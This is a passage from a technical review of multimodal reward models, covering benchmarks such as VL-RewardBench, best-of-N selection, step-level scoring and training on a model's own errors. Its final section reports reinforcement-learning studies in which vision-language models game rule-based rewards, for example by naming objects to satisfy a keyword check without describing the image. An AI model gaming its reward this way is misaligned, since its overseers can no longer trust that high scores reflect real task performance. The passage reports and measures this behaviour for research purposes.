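*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers with expert labels, covering correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The best judges tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both reached 72% accuracy.

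Its successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning. Only 350 of the reasoning pairs have text-only answers, so most of the benchmark does not test how well a model chooses between written answers about a picture.

### Do benchmark scores predict selection?

There is some evidence that prompted judges that use the image pick better answers. Li, Wei and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B generate eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, and six judge models chose among them by comparing pairs. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with how much their selections improved accuracy on MMMU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

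With only six judges, the correlations are very uncertain. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.99 for the higher one and 0.40 to 0.99 for the lower one. The two measurements also overlap, because some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro. General ability could also raise a judge's results on both, since a judge that can solve a problem can pick the candidate that matches its own solution, and the same skill helps it on the benchmark.

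The correlation study did not include scalar reward models, but developers use VL-RewardBench to rank them. Zang and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 65.8% for their InternLM reward model, the same as GPT-4o's. With the benchmark's three parts weighted equally, the InternLM model scored 70.0% and GPT-4o 62.4%. We can't infer from the correlation whether the InternLM model would also be better at best-of-N selection.

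Li, Fan and colleagues have evidence that scalar reward models that tie on a benchmark can still differ greatly. They sorted their edited captions with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the edits that lowered the CLIP score the most, and another on edits that barely changed it. Both heads used the same 2-billion-parameter model, and each trained on 15,000 pairs.

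| Test | Edits CLIP registered | Edits CLIP missed |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, informative categories | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8% | 63.4% |

The 6.4-point gap on hallucination is nearly three times its standard error, if we treat the two results as independent. The gap on reasoning is in the opposite direction, but it comes from fewer pairs and is less certain. Both gaps are from judging pairs. In best-of-N selection, the head trained on edits that CLIP registered had a CHAIRs rate 3.8 points lower than the 8B head's, but the answers it picked for questions were 2.9 points less accurate.

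The two sets of training pairs differ in where the error appears in the caption as well as in how visible it is, so the comparison doesn't quite show that easier-to-see errors train a reward model to use the image. CLIP processes only 77 tokens, and the captions averaged 150 words. In 43% of the pairs the edit came after CLIP's limit, and the second head's training pairs all came from that group.

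The hard questions are another case where benchmark accuracy didn't match selection performance. Of the two main heads, the 8B head was more accurate on VL-RewardBench (68.2% vs. 66.9%), but the 2B head was 3.6 points better at picking among the 8B model's answers. Across all their selection tests, Li, Fan and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy didn't predict the gain from selection in either direction.

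These findings conflict less with the correlation for judges than they seem to. The six judges differed widely in ability, which would probably show up in almost any test. The heads were much closer in accuracy, so what they had learned to compare could matter more than the small gaps between their scores.

### Training on the model's own errors

The candidates in best-of-N contain the errors that one particular model makes. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore retrained their 2B head on those errors:

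1. The vision-language model writes 16 candidates for each prompt.
2. A program labels the candidates. For captions it looks for objects that are absent from the photograph, and for questions it compares the answer with the known one.
3. The program pairs a correct candidate with a wrong one for the same prompt. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from MathVista and MMMU.
4. The head trains on these pairs, starting from the version trained on caption edits.

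The last column below gives the result when the training pairs included none from the second set of captioning prompts.

| Captioning test | Greedy decoding | Head trained on own errors | Same, without pairs from the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 2B captions | 34.6% | 31.2% | – |
| First set, 8B captions | 37.4% | 33.2% | – |
| Second set, 2B captions | 36.2% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| Second set, 8B captions | 40.2% | 34.4% | 35.8% |

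CHAIRs fell by an average of 5.1 points relative to greedy decoding (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). The training pairs came from the same candidate pools as the tests, so the last column is a fairer estimate of how well the method works on new prompts. The reduction there was 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9). Even the 5.1-point reduction is only about a sixth of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle. On questions, the retrained head selected about as well as the 8B head trained on caption edits.

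After retraining, the head's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. Its accuracy on the hallucination part fell from 76.9% to 68.9%, even though the answers it picked contained less hallucination. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's wrong answers coming from other models or deliberate edits, whereas the new training pairs contained this model's own mistakes.

Retraining may not have to lower the benchmark score. The retrained head scored slightly higher than its predecessor on reasoning in Multimodal RewardBench 2, 54.0% compared with 53.3%. With a 4B model and 2,400 pairs, the same kind of retraining raised the VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%.

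A bigger worry is that the study used CHAIR both to label the caption pairs and to measure success. CHAIR checks only for objects on the COCO list, so a caption with the wrong colour or the wrong number of dogs can pass. It also gives better scores to captions that mention fewer things. The head could have learned to pick vaguer captions, and the CHAIRs results wouldn't show it. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking with another measure, such as POPE. They also tested each selector with a single random seed and ran only one round of retraining.

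Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained the 2B answering model itself with DPO on pairs of candidates chosen in three ways.

| DPO training pairs | Captions with an absent object (CHAIRs) | Share of object mentions that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% |
| Highest and lowest scores from the 8B head | 39.0% | 7.9% |
| Correct and wrong, by automatic check | 41.4% | 7.3% |
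| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% |

Training on the pairs chosen by the 8B head gave the lowest CHAIRs, while training on the automatically checked pairs gave the lowest share of false mentions. Training on the 8B head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which left fewer chances to include an absent object. Random pairs achieved much of the reduction in CHAIRs, so this experiment doesn't show that a good selector is needed to train the answering model.

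Selection results were similar for image generation. Qwen-Image produced 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and a program checked whether each picture contained the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. A randomly chosen picture passed 76.5% of the time. Selecting with the 2B head trained on caption edits lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points, while an 8B head trained on automatically checked pictures raised it by 5.4 (interval 0.5 to 10.3). Heads trained on pictures with one planted change raised it by 2.5 points, about as much as CLIP.

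### Scoring each step of an answer

The reward models above all score a whole answer, whereas a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. This might help with images because the misreading often happens in one early step. If a model misreads a bar in a chart and then calculates correctly, a low score for the first step would reveal the error.

*ViLBench* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared outcome scoring with step-level scoring on five benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote 24 solutions to each question, and seven vision-language models, prompted as judges, rated every step from 1 to 5. Outcome scoring used only the last step's rating, while step-level scoring averaged the ratings of all steps.

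The difference between outcome scoring and step-level scoring was small. Outcome scoring was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on four benchmarks, most of them about mathematics or formal reasoning. Step-level scoring was ahead by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes. Tu and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of the last two steps on two benchmarks, and this beat outcome scoring by about half a point.

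MathVerse contains some problems that rely mainly on the text and others that rely mainly on the figure. This difference mattered more than how the judges scored the problems.

| Selection | Problems that rely on text | Problems that rely on the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 58.9% | 51.0% |
| Outcome scoring | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Step-level scoring | 62.0% | 48.9% |

Selection gained about three points on problems where the text was enough and lost about two on problems where the figure mattered. Tu and colleagues conclude that current models are better at criticising text. That seems likely, but the baseline is again greedy decoding. If random sampling lowers accuracy more on problems that need the figure, the judges could have chosen better than chance and still scored below 51.0%.

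GPT-4o was a poor selector in these tests, although it had been the best in Li, Wei and colleagues' study. Tu and colleagues suggest that it rates answers too generously. The procedure was also different, because GPT-4o rated steps from 1 to 5 here but compared answers in pairs in the earlier study. A judge that gives most candidates a 5 can't identify the best one, even if it could tell two of them apart in a direct comparison. The correlation between benchmark scores and selection performance might therefore depend on how the judge chooses.

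Tu and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter process reward model on 73,600 examples of scored steps. They tested it on 600 questions selected because step-level scoring had worked better on them than outcome scoring, so the results can't show which approach is better in general. There was a small sign of over-optimisation. From 8 to 16 candidates, average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 2.3 points for three untrained judges but rose by 0.3 for each of two trained process reward models, theirs and URSA. In one example, URSA gave a higher score to a longer solution with wrong steps. Tu and colleagues suspect that its training on mathematics led it to score complex reasoning more highly.

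### Reinforcement learning against a weak reward

The same weaknesses can do more damage in reinforcement learning, because training changes the answering model to produce whatever earns a high reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with automatic rules as rewards and measured how often the outputs exploited the rule instead of doing the task. On safety questions, where the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones, the 2B model's exploitation rate was 25.5% with a reward for matching the reference answer. Adding a reward for visual evidence, checked by keywords, raised the rate to 27.7%, and the rate also rose at the other three model sizes. The model could earn the extra reward by naming objects without describing the picture correctly. On chart questions, where a judge model checked the evidence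 instead, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. But their comparison changes the task as well as the check, and the model that judged the charts during training was also their evaluator. None of the rewards was a trained scalar reward model.

Even a reliable check of the final answer doesn't make a model learn from images if the model can earn the reward without them. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on geometry problems with every image replaced by a grey canvas, then tested them with the real images. The 3B model got 52% of the improvement that training with real images gave, and the 7B model got 78%. They then built plots of labelled points in which the same question has different answers for different images. After training on these, a 7B model's accuracy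 at finding the right point in more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When they compared the two kinds of training directly, at an earlier stage, training on grey canvases had produced almost none of this gain. Both experiments rewarded correctness and format, but the model could rarely answer the questions about the new plots correctly without the image.
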